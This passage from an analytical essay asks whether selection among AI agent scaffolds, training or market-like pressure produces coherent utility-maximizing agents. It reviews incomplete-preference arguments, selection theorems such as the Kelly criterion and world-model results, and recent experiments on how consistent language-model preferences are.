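Thornley thinks Completeness is the weak point. An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it can't compare them. An indifferent agent will choose whichever option is slightly improved. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this inability to compare a preferential gap.

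An agent that can't rank some of its options can end up with one it likes less than the one it started with. Suppose a coding agent has a fast program, and can either keep it or give it up for a choice between a safe program and a slightly slower version of the fast one. The agent prefers the fast program to the slower version, but can't rank the safe program against either. It might give up the fast program because it doesn't consider the safe one worse, then choose the slower version because it doesn't consider that worse than the safe one.

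The agent's preferences don't force it to do this, and Thornley proposes a rule that prevents it. The agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. It would therefore have to choose the safe program after giving up the fast one. If the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what it will be offered and can predict its later choices, the rule never makes it act against a preference. The rule also protects the agent from every money pump for Completeness.

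Shah replied that coherence theorems do exist, and proved a small one. Suppose an agent can state how much it would pay to move from any situation to any other, and no loop of moves has a positive total price. If the agent would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A, because otherwise someone else could profit by taking it around the loop. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. As Shah noted, an agent that can state a price for every move already has complete preferences. They ended up agreeing on most of the mathematics but disagreeing over whether earlier authors had made a serious mistake by leaving Completeness out.

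Another critic argued that a trader could exploit any gap in the agent's preferences by swapping the two options in whichever direction was profitable, since the agent would accept either swap. Thornley's rule prevents this too, but only if the agent remembers what it has turned down. A base model has access to earlier steps only if the scaffold puts them in its input. A scaffold that discards old text could therefore leave the agent open to this loss, while one that keeps a list of rejected options could protect it. A search over scaffolds could add this list without making the agent's preferences any more complete.

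### A planner and a checker

A scaffold can also create incomplete preferences by dividing an agent into parts. Suppose it gives the base model two roles, a planner that scores code for speed and a checker that scores it for safety. The control program replaces the current version of the code only if neither role scores the new version lower and at least one scores it higher. If a fast version scores 8 for speed and 4 for safety, and a safe version scores 4 for speed and 8 for safety, neither would replace the other.

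The pair keeps whichever version it starts with, because the planner vetoes a switch from fast to safe and the checker vetoes a switch from safe to fast. Neither role's score can fall, so no series of changes can leave the pair worse off than it began. If the pair also looks ahead, it can compare whole plans and avoid dominated strategies by rejecting any plan that both roles consider worse than another.

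No single utility function describes the pair's choices. The pair refuses to switch between the fast and safe versions in either direction, so the two versions would need equal utility. Suppose a third version scores 5 for speed and 8 for safety. The pair accepts it in place of the safe version, so it would need higher utility than the safe version, and therefore than the fast one. But the pair won't replace the fast version with it, because speed would fall from 8 to 5.

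John Wentworth made the general argument in *Why Subagents?*. As *Why Not Subagents?* recounts, he argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders is hard to exploit but has no utility function of its own, because its preferences depend on the path of earlier trades. He also argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences is equivalent to a market or committee of utility maximizers. But a veto works only if there is a current option to keep. When the planner and checker write a new program, they have no current version, so the control program needs another way to choose, such as taking the first draft.

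The control program largely determines whether such a pair wastes effort. If the planner and checker could each edit the code without the other's consent, they might switch between the fast and safe versions until the steps ran out. Majority voting among three roles can also cycle, even if each role has consistent preferences. Adding a veto takes a line or two of code and stops the loop. A scaffold search could easily find that fix and raise the score, but the agent would still have no utility function.

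### Deals between the parts

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell revise the earlier argument. They point out that a committee can often do better by making binding agreements, which make its preferences more complete.

For example, the planner and checker might expect one of two equally likely changes to come up. One raises speed by 4 and lowers safety by 1, and the other raises safety by 4 and lowers speed by 1. They have four possible plans.

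| Plan | Expected change in speed | Expected change in safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto both changes | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the speed change | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the safety change | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Accept both changes | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Both roles prefer the last plan to the first, so they should agree in advance to give up their vetoes. The pair would then act like a single agent that values a point of speed at somewhere between a quarter of a point and four points of safety. The agreement has to be binding, because once a change comes up, the role it hurts would prefer to veto it. In a composite agent, the control program can enforce the agreement. Reaching an agreement may be harder if the roles disagree about the probabilities or dislike the effort of negotiating.

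Sami Petersen has defended incomplete preferences with formal results that hold for choice sequences of any size or complexity. In the example above, an agent that compares whole plans will reject the double veto, which is dominated, but it can leave the other three plans unranked because none of them is better than another for both roles. It doesn't have to decide how much safety to give up for speed.

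But failing to decide can lead to worse results over several tasks. If the pair accepts only the speed change in one task and only the safety change in the next, it gains an expected 1.5 points of each in total. If it accepts both changes in both tasks, it gains 3 points of each. The hospital administrator made the same mistake. A benchmark that scores both speed and safety would penalize it, but one that only checks whether the program passes its tests might not detect it.

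### How much an inconsistency costs

The score lost to an inconsistent habit depends on how often tasks expose it and how often exposure makes the agent fail:

loss in points = 100 × e × f.

Here e is the share of tasks that expose the habit, and f is the share of those tasks that the agent fails only because of it. If 2 percent of tasks expose the habit and the agent fails half of those because of it, the loss is 100 × 0.02 × 0.5, or one point. On an 89-task benchmark, that is about one extra failed task per full run, which is far too small a difference for a search to detect with one or two runs per task.

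A habit can't cost more points than the percentage of tasks that expose it. One that appears in 2 percent of tasks costs at most two points, even if it is fatal every time. To cost five points when half the exposed tasks fail, it would have to appear in 10 percent of tasks. These invented examples show how widely the cost can vary:

| Habit | Tasks that expose it | Exposed tasks lost to it | Loss |
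| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours speed in some projects and readability in others, when the tests check neither | 50% | 0% | 0 points |
| Cycles among three libraries and sometimes runs out of steps | 2% | 50% | 1 point |
| Deletes files that it needs later | 15% | 40% | 6 points |
| Has a planner and checker that keep reversing each other's edits | 10% | 80% | 8 points |

The most damaging habits undo necessary work or repeat it until the budget runs out. Longer tasks give these habits more chances to appear. An agent with a one in a thousand chance of undoing something important at each step will do so at least once in about 2 percent of 20-step tasks and 39 percent of 500-step tasks. Failures of this general kind can be very common. In the travel-planning search by Tian and colleagues, repeating actions and running out of steps initially ruined most of the smaller model's runs.

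Wasted steps don't always lower the score. If a task takes 40 steps and the agent may use 100, it can waste 60 and still pass. The confirmation loop in Terminus-KIRA mostly wasted steps after the agent had effectively solved the task, so removing it could raise the score only a little. A search that also scored the number of steps would count that waste even when the agent passed. But an agent that does permanent damage, such as overwriting the only copy of a dataset, may fail however many steps it has left.

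Also, most of these failures probably don't come from incoherent preferences. An agent that restores an old version of a file may prefer the old version each time it looks at the new one, but more often it has probably forgotten why it made the change. Thornley similarly argues that an agent's loss in a money pump needn't indicate a defect in its preferences if the agent didn't know what choices were coming or couldn't reason about them.

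### How much of premise 3 survives

Premise 3 is true of some incoherent behaviour but false in general. It holds mainly when an agent works against itself within a single task and either has few steps to spare or does permanent damage. Preferences that differ between tasks may never affect a score, a preferential gap needn't cause any loss, and many other inconsistencies would lower the score by a point or less.

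In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the LessWrong user DragonGod asks which environments select for coherence and how strongly. In one reply, a commenter suggests that agents will tend to resolve conflicts among the things they currently care about without becoming utility maximizers in general. The costs described here suggest roughly the same outcome for scaffold search. Premise 3 would be stronger if benchmarks limited steps tightly, scored several goals at once and let choices in one task affect the next. But most of the searches described so far used separate tasks and scored only whether the agent succeeded.

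## Selection theorems: how much pressure, how many environments, how long a horizon

A money pump shows that an incoherent agent could do better, but not that any process will find the better agent, or what that agent will do on other tasks, which is the subject of premise 4. Researchers study selection theorems to fill both gaps.

John Wentworth proposed a research programme on selection theorems in 2021. He wants each theorem to derive the type signature of the agents that survive natural selection, machine learning or competition for profit, which covers what their goals rank, how they represent the world and how they connect to their surroundings. Wentworth counts the coherence theorems as early examples, but he concedes that they don't directly describe selection. They show only that some other strategy beats an incoherent one, and he expects selection to favour the better strategy "all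 else equal". He also thinks the coherence theorems fail for real agents, especially humans, mainly because they make implicit assumptions, such as that there is a resource that works like money.

In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), johnswentworth repeats an informal argument that varied environments favour agents. Selecting a fixed strategy means settling every choice in advance. If the best choice differs between environments, and the system can observe which one it is in, selection can instead favour a system that works out the choice after observing its environment. Suppose a broken program needs one of 1,024 possible repair procedures, so that finding the right one takes ten bits of selection. If there are eight kinds of task, each with a different right procedure, selecting a scaffold with a fixed list takes 80 bits. Selecting a scaffold that tries procedures until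 one works takes only the bits needed to find that routine. Published scaffold searches apply far fewer than 80 bits of selection, so varied tasks should favour the routine over the list, unless the proposer works out the list by reading traces.

This argument offers some support for premise 4, because the same routine would help on a ninth kind of task. But the routine searches for whatever passes the checker, and it has no goal when nobody supplies one. The argument also isn't a theorem yet. johnswentworth expects the important results to concern optima that are broad, meaning they survive small changes to the design, and robust, meaning they survive small changes to the environment. Blind mutation can find only broad optima, because it moves in small steps. A proposer that writes a whole program at once can also find narrow ones, so results about broad optima may not apply to scaffold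 search.

### Kelly's bettor and the long run

The Kelly criterion is a result in which selection does produce a particular utility function. A gambler bets at even odds on a coin that favours her with probability p, which is more than half, and goes against her with probability q = 1 − p. She stakes a fraction f of her money each time, so a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets with W wins, she has

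X₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^(n − W),

where X₀ is her starting wealth. The growth rate per bet is the logarithm of the total growth divided by n. Since W/n approaches p, the growth rate approaches

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

The slope of g is (p − q − f) / ((1 + f)(1 − f)), which is zero when f = p − q. That fraction gives the fastest growth and also maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, reports a stronger theorem, that with probability 1 the Kelly bettor's wealth eventually exceeds that of any bettor with an essentially different strategy by any given factor.

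In Thorp's example, a bettor wins 53 percent of coin tosses, so the Kelly bettor stakes 6 percent of her wealth on each toss. Her money doubles about every 385 bets. A gambler who stakes more than about 12 percent eventually loses nearly everything, even though each bet is in his favour. The table compares the Kelly bettor with two rivals who start with the same wealth and bet on the same tosses.

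| Bets so far | Chance that she leads a rival who stakes 3% | Chance that she leads a rival who stakes 12% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 54% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 84% |
| 3,000 | 79% | 95% |
| 12,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

These figures come from a general rule. If her lead in log wealth grows by m per bet on average, with a standard deviation of s, she is ahead with 95 percent probability after about (1.645 s/m)² bets. She needs about 3,000 bets against a rival whose money hardly grows, and four times as many against one who is merely too cautious.

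Even a good strategy can do badly for a long time. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, where each bet had an expected profit of 14 percent. Kelly betting ended ahead in 870 simulations and multiplied the starting wealth more than a hundredfold in 166, but in the worst case it turned $1,000 into $18. Ziemba accepts Samuelson's point that no finite run, however long, guarantees a good result. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that superior performance can take a very large number of bets when risk is high, but only a moderate number when risk is low.

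A short contest can select for the opposite of Kelly's strategy. Suppose 30 Kelly bettors and 30 gamblers each make five bets, each person using a separate coin. The gamblers stake everything on every bet, and a judge keeps the richest of the 60 people. A Kelly bettor can end with at most 1.34 times her starting wealth. A gambler who wins all five bets ends with 32 times his starting wealth, and there is a 72 percent chance that at least one gambler will do so. The judge will usually keep a gambler, even though his strategy leads almost surely to ruin if he keeps betting.

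Most scaffold searches resemble neither contest, because a benchmark adds results instead of multiplying them. An agent that fails one task doesn't enter the next with a smaller stake, so a search that ranks agents by average score favours the highest chance of passing each task, and logarithmic utility gives no advantage. Selection favours logarithmic utility in Kelly's case because winnings compound, and a different way of combining results would favour a different utility function.

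### Markets that select beliefs

Economists have asked whether markets transfer wealth to the traders with the most accurate beliefs. Suppose Anna and Ben bet every day on whether an event will happen. They put all their money into two contracts, one that pays if it happens and one that pays if it doesn't, and divide the money in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Since both pay the same prices, each day multiplies the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's by

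(Anna's probability for what happened) / (Ben's probability for what happened).

The logarithm of this ratio rises on average by D(p‖b) − D(p‖a) a day, where D(p‖b) is the KL divergence between the true probabilities p and Ben's beliefs b, and D(p‖a) is the divergence between p and Anna's beliefs a. If the event happens on 60 percent of days, and Anna knows this but Ben thinks it is 50 percent, she has a 95 percent chance of being ahead after about 260 days. If Ben thinks it is 59 percent, an error a tenth as large, she needs about 26,000 days, which is about a hundred times as long.

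Alvaro Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), proved a result of this kind for traders who also decide how much to save. Among equally patient traders in complete markets, where people can bet on every possible outcome, those whose predictions stay inaccurate eventually lose their wealth to those who predict accurately. Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended the analysis in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). In their model of complete markets, survival depends on

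ln β − D(p‖b),

where β is the trader's discount factor, the weight given to the next period's consumption relative to this period's. A trader with a lower value than someone else's eventually has almost nothing. If Ben discounts each day by 1 percent and Anna by 4 percent, Ben drives her out despite his belief in a 50 percent chance, because he saves more.

Blume and Easley also show that the result can fail in incomplete markets, where traders can't bet separately on every outcome. A trader who overrates the only asset on sale may save more as a result and outlast someone with accurate beliefs. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that the most accurate forecaster dominates when traders differ only in their beliefs about average growth, but that survival is much harder to predict when they differ in other ways. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*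 (2025) extends the comparison to no-regret learners, which adjust their investments based on past results and don't need to start with beliefs about probabilities.

In complete markets, a trader's survival doesn't depend on any of their tastes except patience. Cautious and reckless traders survive equally well if they have the same beliefs and discount factor. Market selection therefore weeds out bad predictions but leaves many different utility functions, so we can't infer what a trader wants from their survival alone. The theorems also assume that traders maximize expected utility, so they can't explain how agents come to do so.

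### When selection favours a cycle

Selection can also produce choices that an observer would describe as violating the axioms. John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed this for foraging animals in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014). Natural selection favours an animal that gains food as fast as possible. The food on offer now can indicate what will be available soon, and an animal that accounts for this can have cyclic preferences.

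An example with invented numbers shows how. Food A gives 4 units of energy and takes one minute to eat, B gives 6 and takes two, and C gives 7 and takes three. Each pair of foods grows in a different kind of habitat, so the available pair indicates how much energy the animal can gather per minute once it has finished eating. The table shows the animal's total energy gain over three minutes.

| Foods on offer | Later gain per minute | Total from each choice | Best choice |
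| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 3 | A: 10, B: 9 | A |
| B and C | 2 | B: 8, C: 7 | B |
| A and C | 1 | A: 6, C: 7 | C |

The best forager picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. An animal with a fixed ranking of the three foods would gain less energy in at least one habitat, so selection favours the cycle. The forager still maximizes total energy, and its choices are consistent if we treat them as whole three-minute plans. Nobody could use the cycle as a money pump, because the animal's preferences depend on where it is.

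A coding agent could likewise prefer a quick patch to a careful rewrite in one repository and the reverse in another, because the state of the code indicates how much work remains. This doesn't settle whether selection produces utility maximizers, but it makes premise 4 harder to use. Predicting the agent's choices elsewhere requires knowing which quantity it maximizes and what it infers from the available options. A utility function over patches and rewrites would give wrong predictions even if the agent pursued its score perfectly.

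### What an agent must know to do well in many environments

Some recent theorems assume that an agent succeeds across many environments or goals, which is closer to what people want from a general agent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. If she can make good decisions there, and after any similar change, without retraining, her decisions contain enough information to reconstruct how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

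An agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the maximum it could have achieved. The theorem requires regret to stay below a limit δ under every local intervention and every random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention sets or shifts one variable regardless of the values of the others. The agent is allowed to know which intervention has happened. Under these conditions, an observer who knows the utility function can recover an approximate causal model, a description of which variables affect which and how strongly, by watching which mixtures make the agent change its decision. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and shrink to zero as regret does.

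The proof covers only tasks, such as diagnosis, in which the decision doesn't affect the environment. It therefore excludes coding agents, whose commands change the files they are working on. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that do affect their environment. They measure the complexity of a goal by its depth, the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states, transition probabilities that don't change, and a route from every state to every other. An observer can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, using only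 the agent's choices. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In this method, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals. Suppose a flaky test passes 70 percent of the time, and the agent will run it 50 times. Before starting, it must commit either to getting at most k passes or to getting more than k. A competent agent commits to more than k when k is low and switches to at most k near k = 35, which shows that it has learned the 70 percent pass rate.

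For a transition that happens half the time, the limit on the error is:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% | Failure rate 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Someone who guessed 0.5 for every probability would never be wrong by more than 0.5, so an error limit larger than that doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. At depth 2, the theorem doesn't guarantee that even a fairly reliable agent has learned anything, but at depth 1,000, an agent that fails 90 percent of the time must still have an accurate model. The limit is less informative about rare events. If a transition has a probability of 1 percent, an agent that fails 10 percent of the time at depth 50 could be off by 2 percentage points, so it might have learned nothing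 about that transition.

Depth is different from length. A task may take 500 steps but have a depth of 1 if the only requirement is that the tests eventually pass, and at that depth the theorem gives no limit. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model. The long games in which scaffold edits helped most are probably closer to deep goals, since the player must complete one level before the next.

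Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random and rarely see the whole state of a computer, and the theorem allows for neither. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both cases. For agents that act partly at random, the failure rate must be below 50 percent, and the estimate is less accurate. With 50 visits to a transition that happens half the time and a failure rate of 10 percent, the estimate's error is at most about 0.12. Cifuentes assigns a goal with 50 such visits a depth of 101, because the agent has to reach the state and then get the right outcome each time.

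Both DeepMind results and Cifuentes's extension conclude that the agent has a world model, but not that it has a utility function. Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given by the task, and Richens and colleagues give the agent a new goal each time. The latter explicitly assume only competence, not the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which they note current agents don't satisfy. Their theorem doesn't even show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

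An accurate world model is equally useful for opposite goals. An agent that can make the flaky test pass either more than 35 times or at most 35 times, whichever it is asked to do, satisfies the theorem. Knowing how well it understands the test would not help anyone predict which result it would choose if nobody asked for either.

### Coherent reflexes

*Agency and Coherence*, a short essay that its author calls "spitballing", describes selection for coherence more directly. In its example, replicators have random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some replicators go in circles, turning situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Others never return to an earlier situation, so they are better at reaching any situation that improves their chances of reproducing. Selection favours these coherent replicators, and once they are common, they exploit the incoherent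 ones, which increases the selection pressure.

In a simple version of this model, there are ten situations, one of them good, and each replicator has one fixed reflex per situation, which leads to any of the ten with equal probability. By a standard formula for counting trees, exactly one in ten sets of reflexes leads to the good situation from every starting point. Selecting such a set takes only 3.3 bits, and 60 random candidates would almost certainly include one. With 1,000 situations, the proportion is one in 1,000, and 60 candidates would include such a set only 6 percent of the time.

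The search also has to test enough starting points. With ten situations, about 30 percent of random reflex sets reach the good one from a given starting point, but only a third of those reach it from every starting point. A search that tested one starting point would therefore usually keep a replicator that still cycled from some others. Premise 4 has the same difficulty, since success on the tested cases doesn't remove cycles from the rest. Even a replicator that never cycles is consistent only about reaching one situation. The model contains no gambles or competing goals, so it can't show that the replicator would satisfy the other axioms.

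The essay assumes that an agent gives up nothing by being coherent. One commenter compares a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with another that takes 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move on 1 percent of steps. If a single incoherent move loses the race, the faster agent still wins more than half of races of up to 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ is just over 0.5. This holds only when speed decides the winner. If both agents have plenty of time and the judge counts successes, the faster agent is at a disadvantage at any length, and its errors make it fail 18 percent of 20-step tasks. If each incoherent move instead adds two extra steps, the faster agent wins most short races but takes longer on average at every length.

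Scaffold search also lacks the strongest source of pressure in the essay, which is rivals that exploit an agent's mistakes. According to the essay, models that train alone face less pressure towards coherence than agents with such rivals, though enough training could make up the difference. Candidates in a scaffold search usually work alone. An agent that would swap among the same three libraries forever wastes steps only if a task happens to offer all three, whereas a rival that profited from the swaps would keep offering them. Scaffold candidates also vary less than the essay's replicators, because the candidates share a base model while the replicators differ in all their reflexes.

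### Conditions for a theorem and conditions for a tendency

A theorem about infinitely many bets can be roughly true after a few thousand. After 1,000 bets, Kelly's bettor is ahead of her more cautious rival 68 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues found something similar when they tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered model. The model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives.

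A scaffold search that doesn't meet a theorem's conditions may therefore still show the tendency behind the theorem. This is more likely when the search has too few rounds or tasks than when it lacks something structural, such as winnings that compound. The table is for a typical search that tries tens of candidates on tens to hundreds of tasks of one kind, resets the agent between tasks and ranks candidates by average score.

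| Result | What the theorem or model needs | In a typical scaffold search | What the tendency needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelly criterion | Independent bets, compounding wealth, unlimited rounds | Independence is nearly met. Compounding and unlimited rounds fail. | Compounding, and enough rounds to outweigh luck |
| Market selection | Complete markets and equal patience | Both are undefined, because candidates have no wealth and don't trade. | Repeated transfers from poor forecasters to good ones |
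| Cyclic foraging choices | Selection for total gain, and options that indicate what comes next | Selection for gain is nearly met. Whether options are informative depends on the task. | Tasks in which the best choice depends on such clues |
| Richens and Everitt | Low regret under all local changes, and decisions that don't affect the environment | Both fail. | Good results under many different changes |
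| Richens and colleagues | A fully visible environment with no dead ends, and a limited failure rate on deep goals | Visibility fails, and so does the ban on dead ends if the agent can do permanent damage. The failure rate is undefined, because nobody knows the best possible rate. | Low average failure on varied goals with many ordered parts |
| *Agency and Coherence* | Varied, inherited reflexes, and cycles that reduce success | Inheritance is nearly met. Variation is limited to the scaffold, and many cycles cost nothing. | Tasks that expose cycles often and penalize them |

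Better searches could meet some of these conditions. More varied tasks would help meet those of the two world-model theorems, and goals with many ordered parts would help meet those of the later of the two. More candidates and repeated runs would make the results depend less on luck. But none of these changes would make scores compound or give candidates something to trade. For that, a developer would have to design a different contest, such as one where agents carried a budget from task to task and could lose it to one another.

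Premise 4 therefore gets little support from selection theorems. Even if a search met every condition in the table, most of the theorems would show only that the selected agent predicts accurately or models its environment well, and the developer's prompt could give that agent almost any goal. Only the Kelly criterion singles out a utility function, and it does so for gamblers whose wealth compounds. A weaker version of the premise is plausible, in which "it tries to pass the checker" predicts the selected agent's behaviour fairly well on tasks like those in the search. But the coherence argument needs the same utility function to predict the agent's behaviour on other kinds of tasks, under other prompts and when nobody is scoring it, and no theorem here gives a reason to expect that.

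## Coherence that does not come from scaffold selection

Even if selection among scaffolds is weak, composite agents could become coherent in other ways. Gradient training could make the base model coherent before any search begins, or a proposer could write a consistent decision rule into the scaffold. Small gains could also add up as developers build each version on the last. Safety worries about coherent agents would apply just as much to agents that became coherent in these ways.

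### Preferences in the base model

Reinforcement learning is a plausible source of coherence because it scores many more attempts than a scaffold search does. A vendor can run it inside the scaffold it sells, so the reward depends on how the whole agent performs. A habit that makes the agent fail one task in a hundred would cause about 10,000 extra failures in a million attempts, compared with about 53 in a scaffold search that runs 60 candidates on 89 tasks.

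Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether trained models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The models had to answer A or B and saw the options in both orders. The researchers then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

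P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into 50 percent and a large gap into nearly 100 percent. The formula predicted larger models' choices better. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes, whereas coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

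These results are some evidence for coherence, although a forced choice can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports high transitivity when models state their choice in a single token. But models were much less consistent in later experiments that varied the outcomes or the surrounding task.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version of an outcome at least as often as a worse one, and the table shows how often this held across all seven versions.

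| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Each comparison had 20 trials, and one changed answer could create a dip and fail the whole series, so the low scores exaggerate the incoherence. They still show that consistency didn't simply rise with model size. Reasoning made more difference than size, and a developer can often switch it on in the scaffold without any training.

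Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for cycles that random noise couldn't explain. If a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, a single ranking with equal noise on every item implies that it picks A over C at least 80 percent of the time. Seven open-weight models violated this condition more than chance would explain. The formula in *Utility Engineering* allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, which could account for some violations but not for a cycle in a model's usual choices. GPT-OSS 20B had such a cycle when asked whom a runaway car should hit. It usually chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

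Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings and use a different one each time. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking, although in eight of 28 combinations of model and task the fitted mixture put nearly all its weight on one ranking. If a model had three rankings and some prompt reliably brought out just one, choosing that prompt over two alternatives would take only 1.6 bits of selection. Such a prompt would probably have to do more than reword the question, since the cycles persisted when the wording was fixed.

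A model's preferences can also depend on the task it is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while the models wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. In a composite agent, the scaffold sets the task, so a scaffold that prompts the model first as a planner and then as a reviewer might make it buy at one price and sell at another, as Alice did with her oranges.

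### Whether the preferences affect the work

Even if a model has consistent preferences, Premise 4 also requires those preferences to predict what it does in its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the fits predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. This was an outcome the model ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

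Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so the promise made no detectable difference. The models could do better work, since their work won 76.8 percent of comparisons when a line urged them to make an effort. They also didn't ignore the promises altogether, because when winning would fund something generally harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work done with no promised outcome.

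A model might treat the sponsor as fictional, and better prose is only one way to pursue a goal. Zhou and Ackerman mention another study in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a coding agent will use its tools to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

### Consistency over long runs

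Agents can also lose track of a goal stated explicitly in their instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and exposed them to competing ones. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over long horizons or faced adversarial pressure, although some kept to their goals much better than others. The drift seems to occur partly because models increasingly copy patterns from earlier text as the context grows. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) also argues that pressure from the context can undermine agents' goals.

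Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time. They divided error into squared bias, which comes from consistent mistakes, and variance, which comes from mistakes that differ between attempts. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error due to variance. For a single software test that an agent passes with probability p,

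error = 1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is the variance, so its share of the error is p. An agent that always fails the test has an error-incoherence of 0, and an agent that passes nine times in ten has one of 0.9. A scaffold edit that makes an agent succeed more often can therefore make the agent look more incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repair and other tasks, usually at least 30 times per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning and the number of actions. Long runs usually come from hard tasks, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had similar accuracy but higher error-incoherence, so a difference in success rates doesn't explain the result. The mistakes of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent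 than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

Error-incoherence is different from violating the axioms. An agent that followed the same preference cycle on every attempt could have an error-incoherence of 0, while a utility maximizer with noisy judgement could have a high one. The experiment still counts against the idea that a simple utility function will predict what agents do in long tasks, at least for these models from 2025. Hägele and colleagues argue that it takes considerable training effort to make a language model a reliable optimizer. They trained small models to imitate a program that minimizes a function step by step, and the models' consistent error fell faster with size than their variance did.

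Vendors may well make that effort when they train models on long tasks. But none of these experiments compares a model before and after reinforcement learning inside a scaffold. Gradient training could be the strongest source of coherence in composite agents, but these measurements don't establish that it is.

### Coherence written into the scaffold

In one edit, a proposer can add a feature that selection might need many rounds to find, such as a planner that scores every plan on the same scale or a rule against restoring an old version of a file. Nearly all of the optimization would then come from the proposer rather than selection.

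Even a simple edit can make an agent more consistent. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, so the remaining mistakes were more consistent. They consider averaging impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible, but a coding agent can make several attempts on separate copies of a repository.

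Some published scaffolds contain rules of this kind that a proposer wrote. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with two parts: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including itself. The meta agent is the proposer, and the language models' weights stay fixed. In one experiment, the system spent 100 iterations improving at two tasks: predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and designing rewards for training a simulated robot.

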